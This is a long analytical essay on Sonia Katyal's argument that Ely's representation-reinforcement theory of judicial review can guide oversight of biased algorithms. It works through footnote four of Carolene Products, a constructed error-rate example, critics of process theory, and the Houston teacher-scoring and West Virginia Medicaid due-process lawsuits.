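# Sonia Katyal's "Democracy &amp; Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence"

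## The essay and the theory of judicial review behind it

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sonia Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is a short essay on how American constitutional thinking might help to govern biased algorithms. It appeared in the Spring 2022 "AI & Society" issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (volume 151, number 2, pages 322 to 334), and a copy was posted on arXiv in January 2026. Katyal takes her title and most of her framework from *Democracy and Distrust*, a 1980 book by the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely.

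Katyal begins by noting that American courts normally defer to legislatures, except when the political process seems to have ignored the rights or interests of a minority. She argues that AI now poses a similar danger to minorities, because many systems learn from data that leave them out or that record past discrimination against them. She thinks three trends make the danger acute: privatization (contractors take a larger part in government decisions), prediction (officials and firms use AI to forecast what people will do) and automation (software makes more of the decisions). She concludes that AI governance "needs its own theory of representation-reinforcement", which in practice means review by courts or by independent bodies that resemble them. She offers this as a sketch and says that a short essay makes a detailed account difficult.

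### Judicial review and the objection to it

Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down laws and official acts that violate the constitution. The US Constitution does not plainly grant this power. According to Justia's *Judicial Review*, several provisions can support an argument for it, but none proves that the framers intended it. Chief Justice John Marshall established the power in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, using an argument that Alexander Hamilton had largely made already. It was the first time the Supreme Court held an act of Congress unconstitutional, as Levy notes in *Marbury v. Madison 1 Cranch 137 (1803)*. Katyal writes that judicial review "has long drawn its force" from a 1938 footnote. That footnote came 135 years after *Marbury* and gave judges a reason to use the existing power more aggressively in some cases than in others.

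Federal judges need a justification for striking down statutes because they hold office for life and nobody elects them. When they strike one down, they overrule elected officials whom voters can remove. Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar, called this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in 1962, and Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, rank Ely's book among the best-known attempts to explain it away. In a passage that Schacter quotes in *Ely and the idea of democracy*, Ely himself described the problem as an unelected body telling the people's representatives "that they cannot govern as they'd like".

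Some of the Constitution's most important phrases, such as "equal protection of the laws", are very open-ended. Dorf (2004), in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, points out that without some principle to limit how judges read those phrases, nothing would stop courts from replacing elected bodies altogether. Anyone who proposes a theory of judicial review has to supply that principle and explain why judges deserve more trust than lawmakers in the cases where that principle lets courts intervene.

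### Footnote four

Ely took his principle from a case about imitation milk. The Filled Milk Act of 1923 banned interstate shipment of skimmed milk blended with any fat other than milk fat. The federal government indicted the Carolene Products Company for shipping Milnut, a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. The company argued that the act deprived it of property without due process and, according to the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products Co. (1938)*, that Congress meant to protect established milk producers.

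The Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). Justice Harlan Stone's opinion applied a lenient test called rational-basis review, which upholds a law if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. The court presumes that facts exist to support the legislature's judgment, and the challenger must rule out every rational basis for it. Stone wrote that it was "at least debatable" whether to leave filled milk alone, restrict it or ban it, so the choice belonged to Congress and no judge or jury could reweigh the evidence.

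Stone confined this deference to laws on "ordinary commercial transactions", and in the fourth footnote he listed three kinds of law that might deserve less of it. The first was laws that seem on their face to breach a specific constitutional prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights. The second was laws that restrict the political processes by which people ordinarily get bad laws repealed, and he cited cases on voting, the spread of information, political organizations and peaceable assembly. The third was laws directed at religious, national or racial minorities. He suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might disable the political processes minorities ordinarily rely on, and so might call for "a correspondingly more searching judicial inquiry".

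A firm that loses in Congress, like the milk company, can hire lobbyists, find allies and try again next session. A group that other voters despise has trouble finding allies, so its repeated defeats are weak evidence against the merits of its case.

Stone raised the possibility of heightened review without adopting it. He introduced the passage on political processes with "It is unnecessary to consider now" and the one on minorities with "Nor need we enquire". Katyal writes that he "recommended" heightened review, and the National Constitution Center reports that the Court would apply stricter standards, but both read later law back into the note. Only four of the nine justices supported the part of the opinion containing the note. Justice Black declined to join it, Justice Butler agreed only with the result, Justice McReynolds dissented, and two justices took no part.

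Later courts turned Stone's question into doctrine. They now apply heightened scrutiny, a family of stricter tests, to certain classifications, such as race and sex. Under the strictest of these tests, judges typically strike a law down unless the government can show that it serves a compelling interest, according to the encyclopedia entry *Footnote 4*. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, and a court often makes it before anyone has argued about the facts.

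### Ely's two malfunctions

Stone's footnote runs to three paragraphs, and Ely thought nobody had adequately explained how the second and third fit together. Majority rule, after all, seems to let a majority outvote a minority and keep the benefits. Ely (1978) sets out his answer in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, an article he wrote as part of the book.

Ely first rejected two familiar approaches. He argued that judges cannot just apply the Constitution's text, because its key phrases are too open. He also argued that they should not fill those phrases with the values they consider fundamental, because elected representatives have the better claim to choose a society's values. His alternative, known as process theory or representation reinforcement, leaves the choice of values to politics and has judges check that the political process is working. Ely compared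 the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team is gaining an unfair advantage, regardless of which team scored.

On this view, politics malfunctions in two ways. In the first, the people in power, whom Ely calls the "ins", are "choking off the channels of political change" to keep themselves in office and their rivals out. Ely's examples include officials who refused to list minor-party candidates on the ballot and a legislature that refused to seat a man the voters had elected. The officeholders who gain from such rules are the least likely to repeal them.

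In the other malfunction, everyone can vote but one group still goes unprotected. In the passage Schacter quotes, the 1980 book describes representatives "beholden to an effective majority" who systematically disadvantage a minority out of "simple hostility or a prejudiced refusal to recognize commonalities of interest". Ely's article of two years earlier described the majority as "systematically advantaging itself" at the expense of minorities whose support it did not need, with no mention of hostility or prejudice. The book therefore makes motive part of the definition. But even in the article, Ely said that courts should ask how a distribution of benefits came about, and he rejected the more common question of who ended up with how much. A law is therefore not a malfunction in Ely's sense just because it falls more heavily on one group.

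Elections do not solve this second problem, because a majority can vote out lawmakers who mistreat it but a minority cannot. The framers had also tried to protect minorities through a list of rights and a large republic with so many factions that none could dominate. Ely thought both inadequate because no finite list covers every way of mistreating people, and a coalition of groups can still turn on one that its members regard as different. He considered the history of Black Americans sufficient proof.

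### Virtual representation

Ely drew his remedy from a dispute over colonial taxation. When the American colonists complained that Parliament taxed them although they elected nobody to it, defenders of the tax replied that Manchester elected nobody either, and that Parliament "virtually" represented both. Daniel Dulany of Maryland accepted the idea of virtual representation but denied that it applied to the colonies. He argued that Manchester's non-voters were safe because any tax that oppressed them would oppress English voters too, whereas a tax on America might affect no English voters and might even be popular in England because it reduced the tax burden there. Ely drew the general lesson that one can protect people who lack political power by tying their interests to those of people who have it.

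Ely's main illustration is how a state treats outsiders. Suppose a state legislature wants to tax furniture, some of which comes from makers in the next state. A tax on imported furniture alone would cost local makers nothing and would rid them of competitors. The out-of-state makers have no vote, so little in the state's politics would keep the rate from rising until it shut them out. Early in the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court indicated that a state may not impose taxes on goods from elsewhere that it does not impose on local goods. The Court set no maximum rate, and by Ely's reasoning it didn't need to, because local makers who pay the same rate will fight an excessive one, and their lobbying will also benefit the outsiders.

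Article IV of the Constitution works the same way for people. It gives visitors from other states the same privileges that residents have voted themselves, however generous or limited.

The same logic appears in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), where the victim was more powerful. Maryland had taxed the operations of banks it had not chartered, chiefly the Bank of the United States. The Court struck down that tax, but Marshall added that the state could tax the bank's land in common with other land in Maryland. Either tax could have ruined the bank if the rate were high enough. But Ely explained that, because "people are not lemmings", every landowner in the state would resist a ruinous land tax.

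Stone cited *McCulloch* at the end of footnote four, next to a case about South Carolina's limits on trucks. Law & Liberty's *About Those Strange Citations at the End of Footnote 4* finds the choice curious, because in both cases a single state was burdening the rest of the country, which is not a minority. The citations make sense on Ely's account, because the people who bore the burden were not represented in the legislature that imposed it.

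Ely moved from literal outsiders to groups who can vote but lose so regularly that they "might just as well be disenfranchised". He conceded that their claim looks weaker in one respect, since they can bargain and form alliances as others do. But he insisted that some groups had been unable to protect themselves that way for long periods. He thought courts should then require the majority to share the burdens it imposes on these groups, or to give a convincing reason for treating them differently.

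Ely wanted judges to spot these malfunctions because their insulation from politics gives them less to lose. Elected officials are "the last persons we should trust" to spot either one, because they owe their seats to the arrangements in question. Ely claimed no special wisdom for judges, and thought the same insulation would keep them out of touch with what Americans value. He admitted that the job would be "full of judgment calls", and critics, including Doerfler and Moyn, deny that judges have earned this trust.

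Katyal's summary of Ely's theory departs from it by having courts intervene "where fundamental rights are at stake". Ely designed his approach as an alternative to judges protecting rights they consider fundamental. The two accounts agree only if Katyal means rights on which politics depends, such as voting and political speech. Her remark about preserving "the integrity of the political process" suggests that she may.

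Katyal's other departure from Ely is deeper. She describes a "proxy participation" in which judges stand in for minorities and craft a more inclusive solution. In Ely's examples, the proxy is the local furniture maker or the Maryland landowner, and the judge only enforces the rule that ties their interests to the outsider's. For AI, Katyal goes on to propose an independent reviewer who looks out for a group, which is a different safeguard from a rule that makes the powerful live under what they impose on others.

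### The rights a person can bring to court

Someone harmed by an algorithm must base a lawsuit on a legal right, which a theory of judicial review does not provide. Katyal relies mainly on two rights, equal protection and procedural due process. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws, and the choice between rational-basis review and heightened scrutiny matters most in equal protection cases. Procedural due process entitles people to notice, reasons and a fair chance to object before the government takes away their liberty or property.

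Due process claims and claims of bias against minorities address different wrongs. Ely called fairness in individual disputes "process writ small" and the process by which a society makes its laws "process writ large". A person can win a due process claim without belonging to a minority or showing bias. She may win an explanation or a hearing, after which the decision can still be the same. The court victories that Katyal describes, for teachers in Houston and a Medicaid recipient in West Virginia, rested on due process.

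Both rights also require state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A public school district that dismisses a teacher because of a software score has to satisfy the Constitution, but a private school that does the same generally does not, although statutes may still bind it. Katyal recognizes this difficulty, writing that AI carries the risks of political exclusion "but in private industry", where companies can often escape duties that government must meet. Privatization is one reason she thinks minorities need protection, but it also means that the constitutional rights she wants to use don't cover much of the conduct that worries her.

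## Whether biased algorithms resemble majority rule

Katyal thinks some AI systems reproduce the worries of Stone and Ely "almost perfectly". She bases this on several claims about data and one about who controls the software. The claims about data are mostly sound, but the comparison she draws from them is looser than she suggests.

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Developers select those cases or inherit them from earlier human practice. Katyal calls such models "inherently regressive" because using them assumes that past decisions are a good guide to future ones.

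Those past cases often describe minorities badly. Following the AI researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, Katyal separates two causes. Sometimes the people who collect the data miss a group or record it inaccurately. Other times the data are accurate, but the practice they record was unfair. Her example is a program that predicts career success from promotions in an industry that systematically promoted men. Better data collection wouldn't remove this bias, because the records already show correctly who got promoted. Someone would have to make a political judgment about whom a fair industry would have promoted.

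A group can also appear in the data too often. Katyal warns that a model may then associate the group with an unrelated trait and single out its members for extra scrutiny. She cites a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania whose data were likely to over-represent Black families.

Either way, the model repeats the old pattern, and its decisions can become the data for the next model. There is good evidence that this can happen. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a 2022 article by the law professor Pauline Kim, cites numerous studies that found race or gender bias in the results of machine learning, and treats it as settled that algorithms can discriminate. But human officials discriminate too, so Katyal still has to explain why software needs its own theory of review.

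Katyal argues that privatization, prediction and automation have weakened the ordinary checks. When government work is privatized, contractors often claim trade-secret protection for how their software works. With prediction, tax authorities choose whom to audit, and parole boards decide whom to release, partly on a forecast. A taxpayer will find a forecast drawn from how other people behaved much harder to rebut than a false entry in her file. Automation makes each decision cheaper, but the person affected often gets no notice or way to contest it. Katyal worries that the three together let a biased program govern people who never realize it.

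### A constructed example

Katyal doesn't show step by step how a program could favor a majority, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 cases to decide, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. It can use either of two rules, and every error harms the person whose case is wrongly decided.

| | Errors in 900 majority cases | Errors in 100 minority cases | Total errors |
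| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 90 (10%) | 60 (60%) | 150 |
| Rule B | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 200 |

A developer who sets the program to make as few errors as possible will get rule A. If the 1,000 people had voted in their own interest, they would also have chosen rule A, by 900 to 100. The majority gets the rule it prefers without a vote, even if nobody dislikes the minority or knows that it exists.

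That last feature is awkward for Katyal, because rule A doesn't stem from the hostility or prejudice that Ely requires in his book. The example comes closer to the looser wording of his earlier article, although here the majority has done nothing. Katyal's promotion example fits Ely's account better, because the prejudice of past managers affects today's applicants through the records.

The data in the example also represent the minority in exact proportion to its numbers, so the harm can't come from under-representation. The minority would do better if the developer over-represented it. With 900 cases from each group, rule A would make 630 errors and rule B only 360, so the program would choose B. Missing data can still matter, because the example allows only two rules, and with more minority cases to learn from, a developer might find a third that errs on 10 percent of both groups. Katyal's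 complaint about thin data is strongest where such a rule exists and nobody has collected enough cases to find it.

Minimizing errors also differs from voting because it accounts for how badly each group fares. Rule B makes fewer errors than rule A once the minority exceeds a fifth of the cases. A minority of 30 percent would therefore get its preferred rule from the program but lose the vote by 700 to 300.

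Ely's remedy of tying the interests of the weak to those of the strong needs some adjustment for algorithms. In his tax examples, applying the same rule to everyone was enough. Rule A already applies to everyone, but its faults barely affect the majority. Requiring equal error rates would come closer to what Ely had in mind. Under rule B, one in five majority cases is decided wrongly, so the majority would have its own reasons to demand a better program, much as Maryland's landowners would have fought a ruinous land tax.

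### Being in the data and having a vote

Katyal moves from one meaning of "representation" to another when she compares missing data with missing political power. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how the word "representative" came to have several meanings. In statistics, it can mean that a sample matches the population's proportions, covers every group, or was drawn by a method that supports sound estimates. In politics, it has meant standing for others since the seventeenth century, and people still dispute whether representatives need to resemble those they represent.

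A person whose records appear in a training set hasn't authorized anyone to act for her. She can't instruct the model, bargain with it or vote it out. Extra seats in a legislature give a group more power, while extra entries in a police or child-welfare database may just bring it more visits from officials. Katyal recognizes that over-representation can do harm, but this is hard to reconcile with her analogy, since Ely's minorities suffered from too little influence, never too much.

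The comparison still has some merit. Chasalow and Levy mention a scholar who described under-representation in large datasets as a growing form of civic and political exclusion, because governments and firms use those datasets to allocate goods and services. People missing from the data can lose out as non-voters do. But they lose out because nobody counted them, and counting them would not give them a say in the program's purpose.

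Ely's other malfunction, in which officeholders block the channels of political change, concerns that kind of say. Katyal describes it but makes little use of it, although her material suggests an argument. People who don't know that a program decided their case can't campaign to have it withdrawn, and trade secrecy keeps journalists and opposition politicians from doing so for them. A vendor that hides its errors somewhat resembles the officials who kept rival parties off the ballot. The parallel is imperfect, because voters can still remove the government that hired the vendor.

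Mei and Broyde (2025) take this point further in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*. They argue that algorithms that allocate welfare or screen immigration claims exercise public power, and that governments routinely deploy them without legislative authorization or public debate. They think procedural safeguards miss the problem, because the people subject to a system should have authorized it beforehand. They would let local bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils refuse a system within their own domains. An independent reviewer of the kind Katyal wants could reject rule A and still leave the minority without a say in its replacement.

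AI may also affect politics at an earlier stage. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, raises the possibility that AI systems shape the preferences citizens would use to judge them. If so, even an open political process might not reliably check these systems. Ely's theory does not readily address this problem, because it treats voters' preferences as given and concerns only whether the process responds to them.

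### Private companies and the state action rule

The courts created the state action rule, which leaves most private software outside the Constitution. As Doerfler and Moyn recount, the Supreme Court limited the Fourteenth Amendment to state action in two nineteenth-century decisions. In one, the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, it struck down a federal law that guaranteed equal treatment in public accommodations and transport. When Congress banned major forms of private discrimination in 1964, it relied on its power to regulate commerce to avoid a fight over that precedent.

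Katyal proposes addressing the gap with new, independent, quasi-judicial bodies that would provide oversight where people find it too difficult to go to court. Her model is Europe's data-protection law, which requires impact assessments from both public and private organizations. Such bodies could oversee a bank's lending software without anyone having to show that the bank acts for the state.

But the Constitution doesn't create such bodies, so Congress or a state legislature would have to. The protection Katyal proposes against majorities would depend on whether a majority is willing to enact it. Legislatures sometimes do enact such protections, as the 1964 act shows. The new reviewers might also have less power than judges do. In one passage Katyal has them "recommend against" a harmful metric, whereas a court that finds a law unconstitutional can stop the government from enforcing it.

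### Objections from constitutional theory and discrimination law

No one seems to have published a reply to Katyal's essay. Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law*, cites it in a footnote as a discussion of the use of AI in judicial review, which is nearly the reverse of its subject. Several writers have made arguments that bear on hers without writing about her, two of them decades earlier.

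The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe attacked process theory in 1980, the year Ely's book came out, and Ronald Dworkin and others later developed the criticism. In Dorf's summary, they argued that Ely's approach depends on value judgments at least as controversial as those of openly substantive theories. Doerfler and Moyn illustrate the difficulty with two groups whom a legislature might penalize, religious minorities and sexual harassers. Ely needs to protect only the religious minorities, but he can't separate the two groups without a moral judgment about which reasons for penalizing people are bad. Similarly, no principle of fair procedure settles whether it matters more to make the fewest errors, as rule A does, or to give both groups the same odds, as rule B does.

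Katyal concedes, citing Tribe, that critics have rightly faulted Ely for neglecting substantive rights, and she asks for review that demands "a deeper, more substantive equality". But Ely trusted unelected judges because they would leave the choice of values to voters, and that reason doesn't support a reviewer who enforces substantive equality. Dorf's qualified defense of Ely doesn't help her much. He grounds process theory in Americans' broad acceptance of democracy, which better supports keeping the political process open than choosing among measures of equality.

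Katyal could reply that a reviewer of software often doesn't overrule a majority. Nobody elected the vendor, and if Mei and Broyde are right, legislatures often haven't approved the system either. Ely's restraint made sense for judges who strike down statutes, but someone who sends a contractor's product back for correction needs it less. The reply fails when a legislature has knowingly chosen the program.

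Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, argued that footnote four picks out the wrong groups. He set aside cases in which a minority can't vote or organize, which he thought plainly unconstitutional, and asked how minorities fare once they can take part. They are supposed to lose often, because they are few. He thought the fair test was whether a group does worse than an equally small group without its handicaps. He also thought that being "discrete and insular" is usually an advantage. People who live, worship and work together can more easily raise money for a lobby and shame members who leave the effort to others, and they hear news quickly and have leaders they already trust. Ackerman thought "anonymous and diffuse" groups were worse off, and expected victims of poverty and sex discrimination to have the stronger claim to judicial help in future.

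The people a program misjudges are an extremely diffuse group. They don't know one another, and many don't know that a program assessed them. Ackerman's argument therefore strengthens Katyal's case for outside review but weakens her reason for centering it on minorities. Diffuse groups and minorities can overlap. A Black applicant rejected because of a secret score belongs to a community with churches, lawyers and civil rights organizations, but he may not know that others in it have the same grievance.

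Ackerman's account of politics also suggests one way software can be worse than majority rule. In a legislature, a group with 10 percent of the votes can trade its support on one bill for help with another. The 100 people in the constructed example cannot make such a trade with a program that counts errors, and they will lose every time it runs on the same figures.

Strauss, in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete*, accepts much of this criticism. He allows that the footnote may be wrong about which groups lack power, and doubts that judges are well equipped to tell. But he credits the footnote's theory with unifying some of the Supreme Court's greatest successes, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, which held school segregation unconstitutional, and the decisions that required electoral districts of equal population. On this view, a rough account of political weakness can still lead courts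 to the right cases. That is less clear for algorithms, because the harmed group may not be one that a judge would recognize.

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, looks at groups of that kind. Companies already sort people into categories such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens" to choose which advertisements or prices to show them. Other groups have no name, because a model defines them by mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Discrimination law in North America and Europe protects these people only if their group corresponds to one the law already recognizes, such as a sex or an ethnicity, which Wachter thinks is rare in practice. She also finds that the usual grounds for protecting a new group don't apply. Video gamers, for example, have no history of oppression, and a low score from a program doesn't reflect a belief that they are inferior.

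Wachter would protect these groups anyway. She argues that a category people can't see, understand or escape works like a trait they were born with, and that the legal test should be whether people have any control over the criteria used to decide their prospects. Her proposal covers more people than Katyal's analogy, because a theory about majorities and minorities doesn't address groups whose members are unaware of them.

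There is a case for leaving some of these groups out. Ely worried about people who lose repeatedly, and someone whom one company's model marks down as a gamer may do well under another's. But if many firms buy the same model, that person may be shut out everywhere. Due process, which doesn't depend on group membership, offers Katyal a partial answer, but only against the government.

Doerfler and Moyn ask whether courts deserve the role of protector. Ely's argument requires judges to neglect minorities less often than elected officials do, and Doerfler and Moyn think American history gives little support for that. *Brown*, which Strauss counts among the Court's successes, in large part repaired the damage of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision in which the Court accepted segregation. In 1883 the Court took away protections that Congress had given Black Americans, and some of them were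 not restored until the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many of the celebrated civil rights rulings also involved federal judges striking down state laws, so they may be better evidence of a difference between federal and state officials than of one between judges and legislators. Doerfler and Moyn add that courts are less willing than legislatures to enforce positive rights, meaning duties to provide something. This is a particular problem for Katyal, who wants reviewers to require metrics that counteract existing inequality.

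They concede that courts have sometimes protected minorities better than politicians did, and deny only that anyone can generalize from those episodes. In a response, *Democracy and Disenchantment*, Ahmed (2022) describes their target as the liberal belief that democracy needs a powerful Supreme Court, and contrasts this with their earlier, more direct attacks on the Court's power. Katyal could give up that belief and keep much of her proposal. Her quasi-judicial bodies don't have to be courts, and the alternative to them is often a contractor whose work nobody checks, not a legislature that has weighed the minority's interests.

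Katyal would still have to address their observation that an institution that can undo harm can also block help. A body that can reject rule A because it fails the minority can also reject rule B because it doubles the errors in majority cases. If the developer had used race to arrive at rule B, a court would apply the same heightened scrutiny that she wants to use on the minority's behalf.

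## What the court cases show

Katyal uses two lawsuits, one by schoolteachers in Houston and one by Medicaid recipients in West Virginia, to illustrate what judicial review can do about algorithms. She takes most of her account from Hannah Bloch-Wehba's article *Access to Algorithms*. The court records support her main point, that a secret score can deny people a fair chance to object. But the plaintiffs won less than she suggests, and neither group won by proving bias against a minority.

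### The Houston teachers

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on their students' test results, using a program called EVAAS that it licensed from the software company SAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The program compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and the resulting score placed the teacher in one of five bands. A teacher who scored 2 or higher was rated "well above" average, and one who scored below −2 was rated "well below".

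In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, although about a quarter of those teachers left in 2013–14. Katyal writes that the system led to the dismissal of twelve teachers. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts he said the district had terminated over low scores, but according to the court, all twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings. Judge Stephen Smith thought the threat to teachers' jobs was enough, because the plaintiffs sought an injunction, not damages.

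No teacher could check her own score. SAS kept its code and equations secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district didn't audit the results. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

Even with complete records for her own students, a teacher couldn't have verified her score, because it depended on every other teacher's. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's reports. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". Small errors could also have large consequences, since −1.99 and −2.01 fall in different bands even though the difference between them is meaningless.

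Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. An appeals court had held that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves, and that a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case in one respect, because another laboratory can repeat a drug test if it has the sample, but nobody could verify a teacher's score without SAS's proprietary information.

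All of this concerned whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The teachers also argued that even a correctly calculated score was a bad measure, because it was systematically biased against teachers with certain types and sizes of classroom. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that they thought teachers of English-language learners were among those at risk. This argument is closer to Katyal's worry about biased metrics, but it failed. Smith applied rational-basis review, accepted the criticisms for the sake of argument, and held that governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

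The equal protection claim failed the same test, and Katyal doesn't mention either defeat. The teachers alleged that the district classified them by score, not by race or any other protected group, and then made supervisors bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the scores. Smith doubted that this was a classification.

She also writes that the court "ruled against adopting use of the software", which overstates the ruling. The district had asked for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. Smith denied it on the procedural due process claim, which could then go to trial, and granted it on the others. No order barred the program, which the district had stopped using in 2016.

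The two sides settled in October 2017. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, gives the terms. The district promised not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to create a panel of officials and teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

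### Trade secrets

Katyal quotes Smith's conclusion that when an agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy", but she omits the rest of his sentence, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The omission matters because secrecy is one of her main concerns. She calls the use of trade secret claims in such cases "information insulation" and cites her own 2019 article, *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, for the term.

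Under Smith's decision, SAS could keep its code secret, but the district could not fire people based on a score that SAS wouldn't let them check. This puts pressure on the buyer to demand a program that people can verify or do without one. The union's president said the settlement ended the use of such scores for terminations in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

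But the ruling did not show whether the program was biased. The reviewers Katyal proposes would need to know that before they could recommend against a metric.

As a compromise, a court can let an expert examine the software in confidence. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, mention a case in which the owners of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, imposed strict confidentiality on an expert witness. They also cite a proposal to give criminal defendants access through narrow subpoenas and protective orders. Such arrangements could let a court test for bias without publishing the code. They would be less useful to a single teacher with a suspicious score, who probably can't afford the expert.

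### The West Virginia Medicaid case

In *Michael T. v. Bowling*, people with intellectual and developmental disabilities challenged cuts to a Medicaid program that paid for care outside institutions. Each year a contractor, APS Healthcare, assessed every member's needs and used a proprietary algorithm to turn the results into a budget. The contractor's letters gave the amount but no reasons for it. The state official who oversaw the program testified that she didn't know specifically which factors the algorithm used.

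Katyal writes that one woman's funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 "when the vendor began using a proprietary algorithm", a claim that comes from the plaintiffs' complaint. The 2016 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, *T. et al v. Bowling et al*, describes a different sequence of events. The plaintiffs dated the algorithm to about autumn 2011. For roughly three years afterwards, the vendor, APS, routinely approved requests that exceeded its own budgets. In September 2014, the state discovered that the program was overspending and took those decisions away from APS. The number of members with approvals above budget fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015.

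The plaintiffs' funding therefore fell when officials stopped overriding the algorithm, about three years after APS had started using it. This supports Katyal's concern about automation, but it also means that the state's wish to save money explains much of the drop.

Judge Thomas Johnston granted a preliminary injunction in September 2016 after weighing the plaintiffs' stake in the decision, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much a better one would burden the state. The plaintiffs risked losing care that kept them out of institutions. The risk of error was serious because nobody could tell how the algorithm arrived at a budget, and the appeals process tended simply to uphold it. Johnston saw little evidence that clear standards would burden the state. He found the plaintiffs likely to win and restored the named plaintiffs' 2014 budgets, but said he was not ruling on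 the amounts.

The state then replaced the algorithm with a published table. A member's base budget now depended on her living situation, with fixed amounts added for two kinds of problem behavior and for limits in motor and personal living skills. Members could check the answers that produced their budget, ask a panel for more money and appeal if it refused.

In another *T. et al v. Bowling et al* opinion, issued in March 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia went through an example from the state. A person living with family would start with $38,283 to $44,231, then get $4,287 more for extremely serious problem behavior and $5,836 more for limited motor skills, for a total of $48,406 to $54,354. The state's answer was $1,319 too low because its lawyers had used the wrong addition for behavior. Judge Johnston corrected this in a footnote. Under the old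 algorithm, neither he nor the member would have had any way to notice such an error.

Johnston found that the new system fixed the problems with the old one, and he allowed the injunction to expire. The plaintiffs objected that the new system would reduce budgets across the board. But in the state's table, 35.2 percent of members came out more than 20 percent above their 2016 spending and 6.8 percent at least 20 percent below it, though the state would limit changes in either direction to 20 percent. Johnston did not need to resolve this dispute, because due process concerned the procedure and not the size of the budgets.

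The plaintiffs also argued that the table "bakes in" past injuries, because consultants had built it from spending under the old system. This is very close to Katyal's complaint that models trained on past decisions preserve past inequality. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia addressed the argument in a footnote in its September 2018 ruling, *T. et al v. Bowling et al*. Judge Johnston thought the problem would fade as the state recalculated the figures every few years. He dismissed the case as moot because the system the plaintiffs had sued over no longer existed, and said they could challenge the new one in another lawsuit.

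He never decided their claims under the disability discrimination statutes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling* records a final dismissal in August 2019, after the parties privately settled the legal fees.

### Property and minority status

Both sets of plaintiffs got as far as they did because they already had something the law treats as property. The teachers had employment contracts, and the Medicaid recipients had benefits they undisputedly qualified for. The Constitution protects such interests but doesn't create them, so a person without a contract or an entitlement usually has no claim of this kind. Smith cited a Tennessee case in which the court held that teachers who lost bonuses because of another SAS program had no property interest in them. The more than 1,100 eligible people on West Virginia's waiting list would probably have had trouble making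 such a claim too, and so would the job applicants in Katyal's example of a program trained on biased promotions.

Johnston described the plaintiffs as "some of the most vulnerable members of society", but he used this to weigh how much they stood to lose, not as a reason for stricter scrutiny.

Katyal writes that without a court, the injustice in Houston "would have never seen the light of day". The teachers also had a union with more than 6,100 members, whose president searched district documents to find the people affected. This fits Ackerman's argument that organized groups are better able to defend themselves.

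### Why equal protection is harder

The main obstacle to an equal protection claim is *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a Washington, D.C., police recruitment test that Black applicants failed much more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a law is not unconstitutional solely because it burdens one race more heavily, and that the challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. The Court added, in a passage that Nguyen and colleagues quote, that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant", so it can still serve as evidence.

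Rule A in the constructed example would probably survive this test, because the developer wanted only to minimize errors. Katyal acknowledges that intent is hard to prove when an algorithm produces a disparity, but doesn't discuss *Davis*. *Davis* is compatible with Ely, who wanted courts to ask how a distribution came about. It is much harder to reconcile with Katyal's call for judicial review that demands substantive equality, which would require a change in constitutional doctrine or a statute.

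In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The Supreme Court declined to apply heightened scrutiny, partly for a reason drawn from process theory. Legislatures had passed laws to help people with intellectual disabilities, and the Court inferred that the group was not politically powerless. The home still won, because the Court found that the permit requirement rested on irrational prejudice and failed even the more lenient test.

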